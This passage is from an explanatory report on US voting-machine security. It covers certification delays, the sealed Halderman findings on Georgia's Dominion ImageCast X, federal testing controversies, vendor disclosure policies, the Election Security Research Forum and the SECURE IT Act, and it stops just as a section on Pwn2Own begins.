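2. **Laboratory testing.** A laboratory accredited by the EAC tests the system against federal standards. Burt told the senators that certification takes "thousands of hours" of testing for each product. He did not give a cost or say how many months this takes. A small fix probably needs much less, since in 2016 the EAC treated ES&S's update as a modification of a system that it had already certified.
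3. **Federal certification.** The EAC reviews the laboratory's findings and certifies one exact version. Changing anything afterwards can mean going back for approval, even if the change has nothing to do with votes. In 2019 Dominion needed approval to use a new model of Dell desktop computer because Dell had stopped selling the old one, as the EAC's *DVS-100653* (2019) records.
4. **State approval.** Federal certification does not replace a state's own. Many states do further tests, and Burt described California's as extensive.
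5. **Purchase.** The county gets the update from the vendor or, if there is no update, has to buy a different machine.
6. **Installation.** Someone installs the update on each machine. A county has few M650s, so this would be quicker than updating touchscreens in every polling place. But the update would go in through the same insecure disk drive, and an M650 that an attacker had already taken over could pretend to accept it. To be sure, a technician would have to rewrite the machine's internal storage using clean equipment.
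7. **Local acceptance tests.** Officials check that the updated machine works and counts test ballots correctly. The EAC states that its certificate does not mean a system is ready for an election.

Federal certification is voluntary, though ES&S told TechTarget that it submits every machine it offers. There are few published figures for how long the whole process takes, but one Dominion flaw gives some idea of the early steps. *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026) reports that researchers made the flaw public in 2022 and Dominion released a patch in 2023. The React team, which needed no certification, released its patch in four days.

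### How much of the delay is the vendor's fault?

Certification is a real obstacle, and it kept Virginia from updating its WINVotes. But it cannot explain almost eleven years of delay on the M650, because ES&S changed the machine's firmware and had the changes certified during that time. The company could have included a repair, and if it did, it could have disclosed it.

Certification also did little to force repairs. In 2016, the M650's system had to meet federal standards from 2002, and the parts that ES&S had changed had to meet standards from 2005. According to Princeton CITP's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified*, every machine that counties and states bought before 2025 met standards that were "extremely weak on cybersecurity", and most of those machines were easy to hack. A much stronger standard now exists and some machines meet it, but the EAC's *EVS 6.2.0.0*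 (2025) entry lists a new ES&S high-speed scanner, the DS950, under the 2005 version. Counties have therefore had to wait for a certification process that delays every fix without ensuring that the machine is secure.

**Election calendars** also delay fixes, because officials avoid changing equipment shortly before an election. The Village's organisers published their 2018 findings on 27 September, less than six weeks before the midterm elections. Jake Braun, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop that "massive changes are not possible between now and the election", although officials could still take some simple precautions.

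In August 2024 the organisers complained to Politico that it was too late for fixes before the election. They were probably right about newly discovered flaws, because fewer than three months remained and each fix would have had to go through most of the steps above. The organisers were partly responsible for the timing, since DEF CON usually takes place in August and a national election follows in November every second year. It is unfair to blame a vendor that first hears about a flaw in August of an election year if machines still have it that November.

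But Hursti also told Nextgov that participants had found flaws first seen in 2007. Eight national elections had taken place since then, about two years apart. Calendars can delay an installation for months, but vendors and officials had had many chances to deal with these older flaws. Will Baggett, who examined machines at the event, partly explained the delay by saying that officials take voting machines out of storage only occasionally, while internet-connected devices get regular patches.

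Tight local budgets help to explain why counties keep old machines. Alex Padilla, then California's secretary of state, wrote in the organisers' 2018 report that election offices had always been short of money. California set aside $134 million that year, mostly to upgrade or replace voting systems. Congress provided $380 million for the whole country, which Padilla described as the last of the money promised after the disputed 2000 presidential election. Both houses then voted down another $250 million.

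Hovland (2026), a member of the EAC, told a House committee that states had used federal security grants since 2018 to replace paperless voting systems, among other things. But Gibson reports that Louisiana still votes on paperless machines statewide on election day and does not expect to award a contract for replacements until the end of 2026. A software patch cannot give those machines a paper record, so the state has to buy new ones. A shortage of money explains why counties kept the M650, but not why ES&S would leave a known flaw in it.

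Vendors have little reason to spend money fixing discontinued products. ES&S stopped making the M650 just after the Ohio researchers reported the flaw, so no new sales would have paid for the work. But its customers still depended on the machine. For its current scanners, ES&S advertises parts for five to seven years and support for "typically 10+ years". By that standard, customers who bought an M650 shortly before production ended could have expected support until about 2018.

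**Vendor reluctance** is the most likely explanation for much of the delay in fixing the M650. ES&S had the Ohio findings and a route to certification, and it was still updating the firmware. Wlaschin told CyberScoop that the company spent a lot of time addressing "each and every vulnerability" found by its own staff, outside testers or DEF CON hackers, but ES&S would not tell reporters whether it had fixed this one. The company also had no formal way for outside researchers to report flaws in 2018. Wlaschin called its approach "informal" and said he wanted a better one, which ES&S and other vendors later set up.

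ES&S could have warned counties to reformat every Zip disk before using it. This would have needed no certification because it didn't change the software, and it would have cost counties almost nothing. State officials could have issued the same warning. Ohio had commissioned the study and published its findings, and any other state that used the M650 could have read them. ES&S deserves most of the blame for the machine's code, but it shares the blame for the lack of a warning with the officials who knew about the flaw.

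In other cases, the vendor had already produced a fix. The Dominion flaw that researchers made public in 2022 could reveal how individuals voted. About 21 states used the software when Dominion released its patch the following year. In October 2026, Georgia's secretary of state's office told Gibson that there had been no significant software updates since 2019. By then the flaw had become cheap to exploit. Max Springer, a researcher at Princeton, used public records and about $20 of AI credits to work out the order of nearly all in-person ballots in the Georgia counties he studied. With one more public record, he matched 2,200 votes in two counties to the people who had cast them. In response, Georgia advised counties on protecting ballot secrecy and planned to publish less election data that November.

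Puerto Rico had a similar problem. Defense One reported that the security company Mojave Research found at least a dozen serious vulnerabilities in the Dominion systems used there in 2024, but no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Some were already known and had patches available, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Voting Machines Have Real Security Issues*. Dominion was responsible for selling software with these flaws, but once it had released the patches, the remaining delay depended largely on the officials who had to approve and install them.

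It is hard to measure how common each kind of delay is because nobody keeps a national record of which jurisdictions have installed which updates. Darien Kindlund, a data scientist at the security company Insight Engines, told TechTarget in 2018 that the flaws in the Village's report did not have CVE numbers, the standard labels for tracking a vulnerability from discovery to repair. Local officials have also lost some of their help with security problems. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, reports that since early 2025 the federal government has cut security services for states and funding for a national network that vendors and election officials used to share information about risks.

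## Findings kept from the public: Dominion machines in Georgia and federal testing

The Dominion patch that Georgia had still not installed in October 2026 was meant to fix both the ballot-secrecy flaw and flaws in the touchscreen machines on which Georgians mark their ballots. Two researchers had reported the touchscreen flaws to a federal court in 2021, and the court kept their report secret for almost two years.

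### The lawsuit and the machine

In 2017, a group of voters and advocates sued Georgia's election officials, first objecting to the state's paperless Diebold touchscreens. The case is now called Curling v. Raffensperger, after Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger. J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had worked on the California review that found ways to infect the same models with vote-stealing software, and California had withdrawn its approval of them. Halderman wrote in a 2023 blog post that Georgia used the machines statewide until the end of 2019 without patching the flaws. Judge Amy Totenberg eventually ordered the state to replace them.

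Georgia chose Dominion's ImageCast X as part of a system that cost $107 million, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The ImageCast X is a tablet computer attached to a printer. Voters make their choices on the screen, and the printer produces a paper ballot that lists those choices in small text and encodes them in a QR code. A separate scanner counts the votes from the QR code, not the text. Most states keep such devices mainly for voters who need help marking a ballot, but Georgia is one of two states that require everyone voting in person to use them. The plaintiffs therefore continued their case against the new machines.

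In September 2020 the court let the plaintiffs have a machine tested. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University received an ImageCast X and a ballot scanner, set up as they would be for a Georgia election, with the passwords and access cards that poll workers use. They spent about twelve person-weeks on the work. Unlike participants at the Voting Village, they worked under continuous video monitoring and a court order to keep the results confidential.

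### What the researchers found

Halderman and Springall found vulnerabilities in nearly every part of the machine that an attacker could reach. The most serious one allowed an attack to spread from a county's election office to all its polling places:

1. Before an election, county staff use a central computer to prepare files that describe the ballot.
2. An attacker with access to that computer alters one of the files.
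3. Staff copy the files to every ImageCast X with USB sticks, as they normally do.
4. The machine unpacks the altered file without properly checking where its contents should go, so the file can overwrite other parts of the machine's software.
5. A badly designed system service then gives the attacker's program full control.

Other attacks did not require access to the county office. A software update that Georgia installed in 2020 let anyone who attached a keyboard exit the voting app and reach the tablet's settings by pressing two keys. A voter could do the same from the booth by reaching behind the printer and plugging a small device into its cable. The researchers could also forge the smart cards that technicians, poll workers and voters use.

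A program in control of the machine could change only the QR code, which voters cannot read. A recount or audit of the printed text might catch this. If the program also changed the text to match, no audit would find the error, because every record of the vote would agree. Voters would have to notice it themselves. Halderman and his students ran a mock election on machines that changed one vote on every printout, and only about 6% of the voters reported an error.

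Suppose a candidate is losing by 0.5% of the vote. Each switched vote takes one from the leader and adds one to the opponent, so an attacker needs to switch just over 0.25% of the ballots. In a polling place with 1,000 voters, that is two or three ballots. If 6% of the affected voters complained, officials would receive roughly one complaint for every seven polling places, and could not distinguish it from a report of a voter's own mistake.

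Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had used these flaws in an election. His test machine held no data from past elections, so his tests could not have shown whether anyone had. He also wrote that there was no credible evidence that hacking had changed the outcome in any state in 2020.

### Who could read the report

Halderman filed the report under seal, so only people the court approved could read it. The table gives the dates from his account.

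| Date | What happened | Who could read the full report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2021 | Halderman filed the report. | The court, and the lawyers and expert witnesses in the case, including the secretary of state's lawyers |
| December 2021 | The court told the parties to share it with Dominion. | Dominion as well |
| February 2022 | The court let the researchers send it to CISA. | CISA as well |
| March 2022 | Dominion hired the research organisation MITRE to respond to it. | MITRE as well |
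| 3 June 2022 | CISA published an advisory on nine flaws. | No change, but the public could read CISA's summary |
| June 2023 | The court released the report. | Everyone, apart from a few technical details that the researchers had proposed to remove |

Totenberg sealed the report because she feared somebody could use it to hack Georgia's system during an election, according to the AJC. Coordinated disclosure normally begins with the vendor, but for the first five months the seal also kept the report from Dominion, the only company that could write a fix.

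Parts of 16 other states also used the ImageCast X. Their election officials waited longer and seem to have had no official warning until about the end of May 2022, eleven months after Halderman filed the report. Louisiana used the machines for early voting with no paper record, and Halderman thought many of the flaws probably affected machines set up that way too. CISA's director, quoted by ExecutiveGov, said the agency had worked with election officials in the week before it published.

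CISA's advisory, *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022), recommended dealing with the flaws "as soon as possible" and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. An attacker would need physical access to a machine, access to the central computer, or a way to change files before staff loaded them. CISA (2022) added in an accompanying alert that careful precautions could prevent or detect such attacks. The federal certifier, the EAC (2022), issued its own advisory and offered to take reports from researchers who could not reach a manufacturer. Dominion insisted that its equipment was safe, according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues vulnerability advisory for select Dominion voting equipment, urges updates*. Halderman complained that CISA had given too little detail for officials to understand why its precautions mattered or which to take first.

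### What secrecy gained and cost

The seal kept instructions for the attacks out of public view during the 2022 midterm elections, while Dominion wrote and tested a fix. The EAC certified that fix three months before the court released the report. In that respect, the case resembles successful coordinated disclosure. No attack from that period is known, though nobody can say whether the seal prevented one.

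The protection was weaker than it looked, however, because outsiders already had the software. In January 2021, local officials in Coffee County, Georgia, let unauthorised people examine and copy the voting system. Skoglund (2022), in a declaration for the lawsuit, reported that they took complete copies of software and data from the central server, the ImageCast X and a scanner. By June 2021, at least ten people linked to at least seven organisations had received copies. Anyone with a copy could look for the same flaws. When Halderman filed his report in July 2021, the seal kept election officials in other states from reading it, but outsiders still had their copies of the software.

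Secrecy also confused the public debate. In early 2022 Georgia asked Totenberg to release the report to clear up what people were saying about it. According to a column by Jessica Huseman of the news site Votebeat, reproduced by Election Law Blog, Totenberg was unhappy about the report's "political treatment" but would not release it until she had seen the proposed redactions. Susan Greenhalgh, an election security adviser, and Philip Stark, a statistician, replied that the column was "riddled with inaccuracies" and that Huseman had not asked Halderman for comment (Free Speech For People, 2022). Readers could not check the report for themselves. The court released it more than a year later, after Raffensperger, Dominion, CISA and the plaintiffs had all asked for its release.

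Earlier publication might not have led Georgia to act sooner. Raffensperger's lawyers had the report from the first day, and the state did not install the fix even after the flaws became public. Secrecy did more harm to people outside the case, particularly officials in other states who used the same machine and had to decide how much to spend on protecting it.

### Dominion hires MITRE

MITRE is a non-profit organisation that does much of its research for the US government. Its *Independent Technical Review* (2022) states that Dominion retained MITRE's election security laboratory through the law firm Susman Godfrey. MITRE concluded that the attacks in Halderman's report were "operationally infeasible".

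Raffensperger welcomed the review, saying in a statement published by AllOnGeorgia that it confirmed Georgia had "the toughest safeguards" and that "voting machines do not flip votes". The second claim goes well beyond a finding that certain attacks would be impractical. Raffensperger had also argued that Halderman found the vulnerabilities only because he had unusual access to the system, and that ordinary security procedures would stop a real attack.

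Halderman replied that testers routinely receive passwords, and that his report described several ways to get past them. He made three main objections to MITRE's work:

- **No testing.** Dominion did not give MITRE the equipment or the software, so MITRE could only assess the attacks on paper.
- **A false assumption.** MITRE assumed "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software. Coffee County had already lost control of both. A later election director there described equipment stored in a room with a leaking roof and an unlocked door to the outside. Georgia has 159 counties, and Halderman did not believe that all of them could keep intruders out.
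- **CISA's advice.** CISA had examined the same flaws and told officials to deal with them as soon as possible.

By 16 June 2023 more than 25 security experts had asked MITRE's chief executive to withdraw the review.

MITRE could be right even though Dominion paid it, and Halderman was also working for one side in a lawsuit. CISA, which was not a party to the case, confirmed the flaws. It also agreed with MITRE that an attacker needs some kind of access, so the dispute is mainly about how hard that access is to get. Halderman has the better evidence on this point, because unauthorised people had already spent hours with a Georgia county's system. Nobody has shown that an attacker with access could change votes in a real Georgia election without being noticed. But MITRE's conclusion depends on every county keeping its equipment secure, and at least one had failed to do so.

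### The update Georgia did not install

Dominion's new software, Democracy Suite 5.17, entered federal testing in October 2022, ten months after the court told the parties to send Dominion the report. The EAC certified it about five months later, on 16 March 2023. Halderman and Springall did not receive a copy, so they could not check whether it fixed the flaws.

Raffensperger announced that Georgia would not install the update until after the November 2024 presidential election. Until then, the state planned "health checks" in each county to compare the machines' software with the approved version. Halderman objected that a successful check would only confirm that a machine was running the vulnerable software, and that malicious software could fake the result. He also thought announcing the delay was worse than doing nothing, because it gave attackers almost 18 months to prepare.

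Georgia did not install the update after that election either, partly for lack of money. An Associated Press report carried by PBS said that Republican legislators had not given Raffensperger, also a Republican, any funds for the work. In June 2026 the State Election Board, a separate body that makes election rules, said in its *Guidance and Authorization for Emergency Paper Ballot Procedures* (2026) that the machines had received no comprehensive security update since the state first deployed them. The board was in dispute with Raffensperger, so its statement alone might not be conclusive, but his own office told Gibson much the same in October.

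The board then tried to force the update:

- A draft rule for its August meeting, the Georgia State Election Board's *Rule 183-1-11-.01 Ballot Secrecy* (2026), would have required the secretary of state to update the software by 15 September. It is unclear whether the board adopted it.
- On 1 October, a divided board voted for an update. Some members also voted to invite federal agencies to help if the secretary of state did not comply, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026).
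- The board's executive director then asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and prohibit counting by QR code, as Groves (2026), in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*, reported. Early voting was due to begin on 13 October.

There is no sign that Georgia installed the update before the November election. October was a bad time to change software in every county because voting was about to start. By then, a certified fix had been available to the state for three and a half years.

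Legislators also postponed a change that would have made one kind of attack easier to notice. In 2024 they banned the use of QR codes for the official count from 1 July 2026, but they never settled on a replacement. In a special session in June 2026, they delayed the ban until 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia’s QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). Some voting-rights activists had supported a delay because a rushed change could confuse people at polling places. Billard and Emerson (2026), writing for Verified Voting, confirmed that Georgians would keep using the ImageCast X for the 2026 elections.

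In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the lawsuit without ordering Georgia to repair or replace its Dominion machines. The judge wrote of "substantial concerns" but found that the plaintiffs had not proved that the state's actions injured them. They appealed, and no outcome seems to be public. Before the dismissal, the case had forced Georgia to give up its Diebold machines and had produced the most thorough independent study of a widely used American voting machine in more than ten years.

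### Mojave Research and the Puerto Rico machines

In Georgia, a judge decided who could read the findings, and both sides could ask her to reconsider. During Donald Trump's second term, federal officials had a company test voting machines without any such arrangement.

The company was Mojave Research, and its executives described the work at the Voting Village in August 2026. It was already doing unrelated work for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, when officials asked its staff in 2025 to go to Puerto Rico and copy a Dominion voting system. The system had been used in a real election, and the staff were to copy it without vendor supervision. Reuters linked the operation to allegations that Venezuela had hacked Puerto Rico's machines. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, denied that Venezuela was the reason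 and said the examination concerned technical vulnerabilities.

Mojave spent about six weeks on the analysis. According to Defense One, it found about a dozen serious software vulnerabilities, none of them new, and used five of them in successful attacks. It also found firewalls switched off, passwords that were easy to crack, and working cellular modems that gave attackers another way into software that was supposed to be isolated. Mojave's preliminary finding was that nobody seemed to have exploited the weaknesses or altered votes. However, it had examined only one system in one jurisdiction, and its chief executive, Jason Wareham, had wanted another six months to a year to study the data.

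Nobody disputes that the work then stopped. Wareham said officials had asked him to expand the team from about 10 people to 60. Manbir Gulati, the chief technology officer, said Mojave had authorisation for a second project and money for equipment. Wareham said he received an order to stop work on the day he expected the larger contract to go ahead.

The reason for Mojave's removal is disputed. Wareham believes it was partly that the company found no proof that the 2020 election was manipulated. He blamed a "White House-adjacent" group and said he was told that the effort was led by Kurt Olsen, a Trump adviser who promotes the false claim that Trump won in 2020. Wareham did not claim to have direct proof that the White House ordered the removal. But Reuters had reported in April that Olsen pressed Mojave to widen its search, then called for its work to end and accused it of secretly taking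 money from the billionaire George Soros. Wareham denies receiving any.

ODNI has said that the contract ended because Mojave had completed its analysis. That could be true of the first contract, but it would not explain why the second was canceled. The White House, ODNI and Olsen did not respond to Defense One's questions. Mojave's loss of business when the work stopped is a reason for some caution about its account. Gulati said that the ODNI staff overseeing the work never pressed Mojave to write anything untrue or politically slanted.

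Mojave's report of about 100 pages had still not been published, though Wareham said he had been asking for its publication for roughly a year. Gulati said he had been in discussions with Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business in 2025, and that it planned no changes before November. Liberty said that as of August 2026, more than a year after the operation in Puerto Rico, it had not received the report. These accounts could both be true if the two companies talked but Mojave did not hand over the report.

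ODNI also prepared its own assessment of voting-machine vulnerabilities, which recommended software updates and did not find that anyone had changed votes. The Standing (2026), summarising a Reuters report of 19 June, said that White House officials had blocked its release for months, according to three sources. On 16 July the White House announced the release of assessments and reports dated from January 2020 to June 2026. The announcement, reposted by the forum user Red6 (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Electronic Voting and Ballot-Counting Systems*, presented them as proof that the government had long known the machines were exposed to attack. It is unclear whether the blocked assessment was among them. Defense One reported that the documents did not show that China had altered votes or gained the ability to manipulate voting systems.

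Some officials allegedly wanted to use security concerns to remove the machines. Two sources in a Reuters report, carried by Aaj TV as *Trump officials tried to ban half of US voting machines*, said Olsen aimed to invalidate Dominion's machines before the 2026 midterms. Paul McNamara, a senior aide to Gabbard, asked the Commerce Department to consider declaring Dominion's chips and software a national security risk. The sources said the plan collapsed because its supporters could not provide evidence. In IBTimes UK's *Trump Admin Pushed to Strip Voting Machines From Half of America*, an ODNI spokesperson denied that ODNI or McNamara had briefed the department on such a ban or coordinated one with it. Olsen and McNamara did not respond.

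### The request to CISA

In October 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported another attempt at secret testing. Mannix and Clark (2026), in *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency to Secretly Acquire*, wrote that a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and report the findings for delivery to the White House. The account comes from two unnamed former officials with knowledge of the request.

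CISA was also told not to inform the vendor of any flaws, according to the longer extract in Slashdot's *Trump DHS Officials Asked CISA To Secretly Aquire and Hack* (2026). CISA normally informs vendors, as it did with the ImageCast X in 2022. One former official feared that the White House could keep the findings "in their back pocket" and use them to reject an election result it disliked, but the appointees' actual purpose is unknown. CISA's staff answered that the job was impossible, partly because the administration had just laid off the people able to do it. The appointees eventually stopped asking, and on this account CISA never acquired or tested a machine.

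The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *DHS officials asked CISA to secretly hack voting machine* that the White House defended its election security record. DHS had told PropPublica for an earlier article that it cut CISA's election work because the agency had strayed from its legal duties into "electioneering". That explains the cuts but does not address the alleged request. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security told The IT Nerd that testing voting machines was not unusual, but that he was concerned about the lack of openness and the instruction to keep the findings from the manufacturer.

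In January 2026, before ProPublica's article appeared, three election technology companies told Votebeat (2026) that they had cut back on the sensitive information they shared with CISA, though none would say so publicly for fear of reprisals. Some feared that officials could expose details of their vulnerabilities or use them against the companies. Some state authorities also told Mannix and Clark that they no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with CISA. If vendors and states stop reporting flaws to CISA, it will have less to pass on to other places that use the same machines.

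## Two events with disclosure terms agreed in advance

The organisers of two events decided before testing began when the public would see the findings. The Election Security Research Forum brought voting-machine vendors and outside researchers together in September 2023. Pwn2Own, a recurring contest that pays researchers for breaking into widely used products, added AI software to its targets in 2025. Nobody had settled in advance when to publish the findings on voting machines in Georgia or Puerto Rico, and in both cases the argument lasted more than a year.

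### How the Forum worked

The Forum took five years to arrange. In August 2018, while vendors were criticising that year's Voting Village, the industry formed a group within IT-ISAC, a non-profit through which technology companies share threat information. According to IT-ISAC's *ESRF Event Report* (2024), the group made coordinated disclosure its main goal that October. Its members published their first disclosure policies in August 2020, but the pandemic and that year's elections slowed planning for a live event.

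Three vendors, ES&S, Hart InterCivic and Unisyn Voting Solutions, met the researchers at MITRE's election security laboratory. Dominion had hired the laboratory the year before to respond to Halderman's report. After an introduction to elections and a talk by each vendor, the researchers had a day and a half with ballot scanners, ballot-marking devices and electronic pollbooks. Each vendor had its own room, and researchers could move between them. Some vendors supplied devices for researchers to break, along with intact ones for comparison.

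An advisory board chose the researchers for their technical experience and their commitment to coordinated disclosure. Its eight members included a Microsoft employee, election specialists, and co-founders of Bugcrowd and HackerOne, two companies that run bug bounties. Both companies suggested researchers from their own platforms. No board member worked for a voting-machine vendor, so the vendors did not pick their own testers. But the vendors' group had set up the board, and each vendor decided which equipment to bring.

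At first the researchers had no passwords or other special access. Some vendors later gave them administrator credentials so they could test what a dishonest insider might do. IT-ISAC presents this partly as a way to make up for the short testing time, since a well-funded attacker could spend months getting the same access. It also reports that vendors' staff became more willing to help as the event went on.

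Even with that help, the test was small. Cohen and Woolslayer, in *Securing Our Elections Through Vulnerability Testing and Disclosure*, put the number of researchers at 15. Over a day and a half, that comes to about 22 person-days, divided among three vendors. Halderman and Springall spent about 60 person-days studying Dominion's machines.

### What the researchers signed, and what protected them

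The researchers signed a participation form with ground rules on physical safety, disclosure and communication with outsiders, and agreed to follow each vendor's disclosure policy. In return they received a safe harbour. They did not sign non-disclosure agreements.

ES&S (2020) promised to treat research under its policy as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and not to sue anyone under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around technical locks. It also waived any of its own terms that would interfere with the research. Hart InterCivic's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2020) uses almost the same wording. Both companies promised not to take legal action over "accidental, good faith violations", so a researcher who deliberately published too early could not count on that promise.

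Outside the Forum, these policies offer much less to someone who wants to test a voting machine. Hart's covers the company's own networks and public websites, and it excludes physical attacks and attempts to make a system stop working. Researchers must ask to test unreleased voting equipment, and Hart considers each request separately. ES&S's policy also covers the company's own systems. ES&S accepts reports about products its customers own but does not authorise testing of equipment belonging to state or local governments. It is less clear how far the safe harbour would protect someone who bought an old ES&S scanner on eBay, as the Village's organisers did.

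### Why the vendors brought equipment that was not yet in use

All the software configurations at the Forum were new and no election office had used them, though some of the hardware may already have been in use. Government Technology's *New Effort Aims to Improve Election Tech Vulnerability Tests* gives two main reasons for using new configurations. Vendors would not have had time to fix flaws in existing machines and get the fixes certified before the 2024 elections, and the organisers did not want new findings to make voters distrust machines they were about to use.

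When testing takes place before certification, a vendor can fix any flaws found before it submits the system to a laboratory, and no county has to install an update later. This avoids most of the steps that would have delayed a repair to the M650. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab suggests that a vendor could concentrate its testing in this period and then review each product once a year while customers are using it.

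The Forum did not include the yearly review. It also gave officials little information about the machines they would use in 2024, although a new version of a product often shares code with the old one, so a flaw in one may well exist in the other. ES&S's *Election Security Research Forum* (2023), a list of questions and answers, tells officials worried about equipment they already own to ask the manufacturer. Jennifer Morrell, an election consultant on the advisory board, told *Government Technology* that continuing to test only unused equipment may not be sustainable, because elections take place all the time.

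### What the vendors found and fixed

The researchers submitted 21 reports. Cohen and Woolslayer say the researchers' attempted attacks included stuffing a ballot box, disabling a scanner, registering misleading web addresses and getting into a workstation through its front panel. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's co-founder and another board member, said most of the issues concerned hardware or were "garden variety" software bugs.

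Neither account gives the number of reports each vendor received or confirmed, or the number of flaws it fixed. A report is only a claim that something is wrong, so 21 reports do not necessarily mean 21 vulnerabilities. Cohen and Woolslayer write that the event made products more secure, but they give no example of a fix, and they work for HackerOne, which helped organise the event.

By May 2024 all three vendors had published their own responses, which IT-ISAC's report links to but does not summarise. According to the report, the vendors and researchers were still working to confirm and address the findings about eight months after the event. ES&S's *Partnerships and Independent Research Offer New Protection for Elections* (2024) says that manufacturers "will address" what the researchers found, but does not name any flaw. It also argues that coordinated disclosure can produce public reports,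 whereas other independent tests of ES&S machines stay confidential so that hackers do not get a "roadmap".

IT-ISAC called the Forum "unquestionably a success", which seems fair judged by the Forum's main aim of building trust between researchers and vendors. Some researchers said it was the most collaborative live hacking event they had attended. IT-ISAC also said it was not trying to find every vulnerability or to prove that there were none. The published totals do not establish whether the Forum made voting machines safer.

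### The request to stay silent after 120 days

In its policy, ES&S told researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until the company had fixed it or "at least 90 days" had passed. CyberScoop described 90 days as a standard period among researchers. Hart asked for at least 120 days. Under both policies, a researcher could eventually publish even if the vendor had done nothing.

However, IT-ISAC's report notes that some vendors' policies may ask researchers to stay silent even after 120 days if no patch exists. It does not name the vendors. The wording is not in ES&S's 2020 policy or Hart's August 2020 policy, so it may come from Unisyn's policy or another version of Hart's.

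IT-ISAC defends the request on the grounds that certification can delay a patch the vendor has already written. The Georgia case shows the problem is real. If a 120-day deadline had started when the court told the parties to share Halderman's report with Dominion, it would have expired almost a year before the EAC certified the fix.

A longer deadline would deal with that problem, though, without removing the deadline. If a researcher has to wait indefinitely for a patch, the vendor can delay publication by delaying the patch. A vendor that never repairs a discontinued machine like the M650 could keep the flaw secret permanently. The safe harbour makes this worse, because a researcher who publishes before the patch may lose legal protection. IT-ISAC says that the wording is "not meant to impede disclosure" and calls the matter open for discussion, but a researcher deciding whether to publish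 has to rely on the policy as written.

The word "fixed", which neither ES&S nor Hart defines, can also cause trouble. If it means that the vendor has written a patch, researchers could publish while every county is still waiting for certification. If it means that customers have installed the patch, researchers might wait for years, as they would have in Georgia. A usable policy would have to specify which of these events allows researchers to publish, and set a final date in case it never happens.

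### Who was missing, and the second Forum

The board did not invite researchers who had been involved in litigation related to election technology companies, because of possible conflicts of interest. Some of the researchers it did invite had worked at the Voting Village, so the rule did not exclude everyone who had embarrassed a vendor, but it would probably have excluded Halderman. A lawsuit has been one of the few ways for an independent researcher in the United States to get extended access to a current voting system, so the rule may have excluded some of the people who knew such systems best.

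Dominion and Clear Ballot, another manufacturer, did not take part, and IT-ISAC gives no reason for either absence. IT-ISAC's *Elections Industry-SIG* page lists both among the members with disclosure policies, so both had accepted the general idea of disclosure. Clear Ballot says it tries to fix vulnerabilities within 90 days "if possible". Dominion's absence was more serious because Georgia had still not installed its update.

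The Forum also left out much of the equipment that election offices use. It concentrated on devices that voters encounter at a polling place, and its published equipment list does not include election management systems, which the Village also lacked in 2018.

After the event, the organisers hoped to hold a larger Forum in 2025 with more researchers, vendors, and state and local election officials. There is no public sign that it took place. The organisers had also identified slow certification as the main obstacle to getting patches onto machines, and planned to spend 2024 looking for ways to speed it up.

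### The SECURE IT Act

A bill in Congress would have made something like the Forum a continuing programme. Senators Mark Warner and Susan Collins introduced the *SECURE IT Act* (2023) in May 2023, four months before the Forum, and again in May 2025. Representatives David Valadao and Chris Deluzio introduced a House version, the *SECURE IT Act* (2025), that November.

The first part of the bill would require penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system, before the EAC certifies it. The second part would create a five-year pilot programme in which vendors could volunteer their systems, including source code, for testing by researchers who had passed background checks. A vulnerability would then go through these steps:

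1. The researcher notifies the vendor, the EAC and the Secretary of Homeland Security, and otherwise keeps the vulnerability confidential for 180 days.
2. If the vulnerability is critical or high in severity, the vendor sends state and local election officials a patch or some other protection.
3. If the patch is for a certified system, the EAC reviews it within 90 days. If the EAC misses that date, the patch counts as certified.
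4. After 180 days, the EAC notifies CISA so that the vulnerability can go into the public CVE database.

The bill deals with certification and disclosure together, which the vendors' policies cannot do. Its safe harbour would be law rather than a company's promise, and would cover publication as well as testing, so a researcher could publish on day 181 without the vendor's permission.

The timetable is still tight. If a vendor took 90 days to write a patch and the EAC took another 90 to review it, confidentiality would end on the day the patch was certified. States with their own approval process would only be starting their reviews, and no county would have installed the patch. The bill sets no deadline for the vendor to submit the patch and does not require anyone to install it. Automatic certification would push the EAC to work quickly, but it could also let a patch into voting machines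 before the EAC had finished checking it.

Step 1 is probably harder to accept now than in 2023, because the federal government learns about every unfixed vulnerability at once, and some election technology companies have already cut back on what they tell CISA.

Vendors did not oppose the idea when it first appeared. Tom Burt, the ES&S chief executive, welcomed the bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2023), saying that testing by independent experts helps equipment stay "ahead of threats". His support is consistent with his 2018 letter to the senators, since the bill would require vetting.

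Only the first part of the bill, the penetration-testing requirement, has become law. The Office of Senator Susan Collins announced that Congress had included it in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026. That section of the act does not contain the disclosure programme. Congress Docket's *SECURE IT Act* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, showed in June 2026 that the House bill had not moved since the day it was introduced.

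The new law may not change much in practice. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission told election officials in its *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026) that it had already required penetration testing since late 2022, including for systems that vendors submit under the older standards. Manufacturers and accredited laboratories manage those tests. The law does not give outside researchers access to the machines or require anyone to publish the results, so it leaves out the parts of the bill that most resembled the Forum.

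### How Pwn2Own works

Pwn2Own is a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme owned by the security company Trend Micro. A "zero-day" is a vulnerability for which the vendor has not yet released a fix. The programme pays researchers for vulnerabilities in many companies' products and reports them to the vendors.

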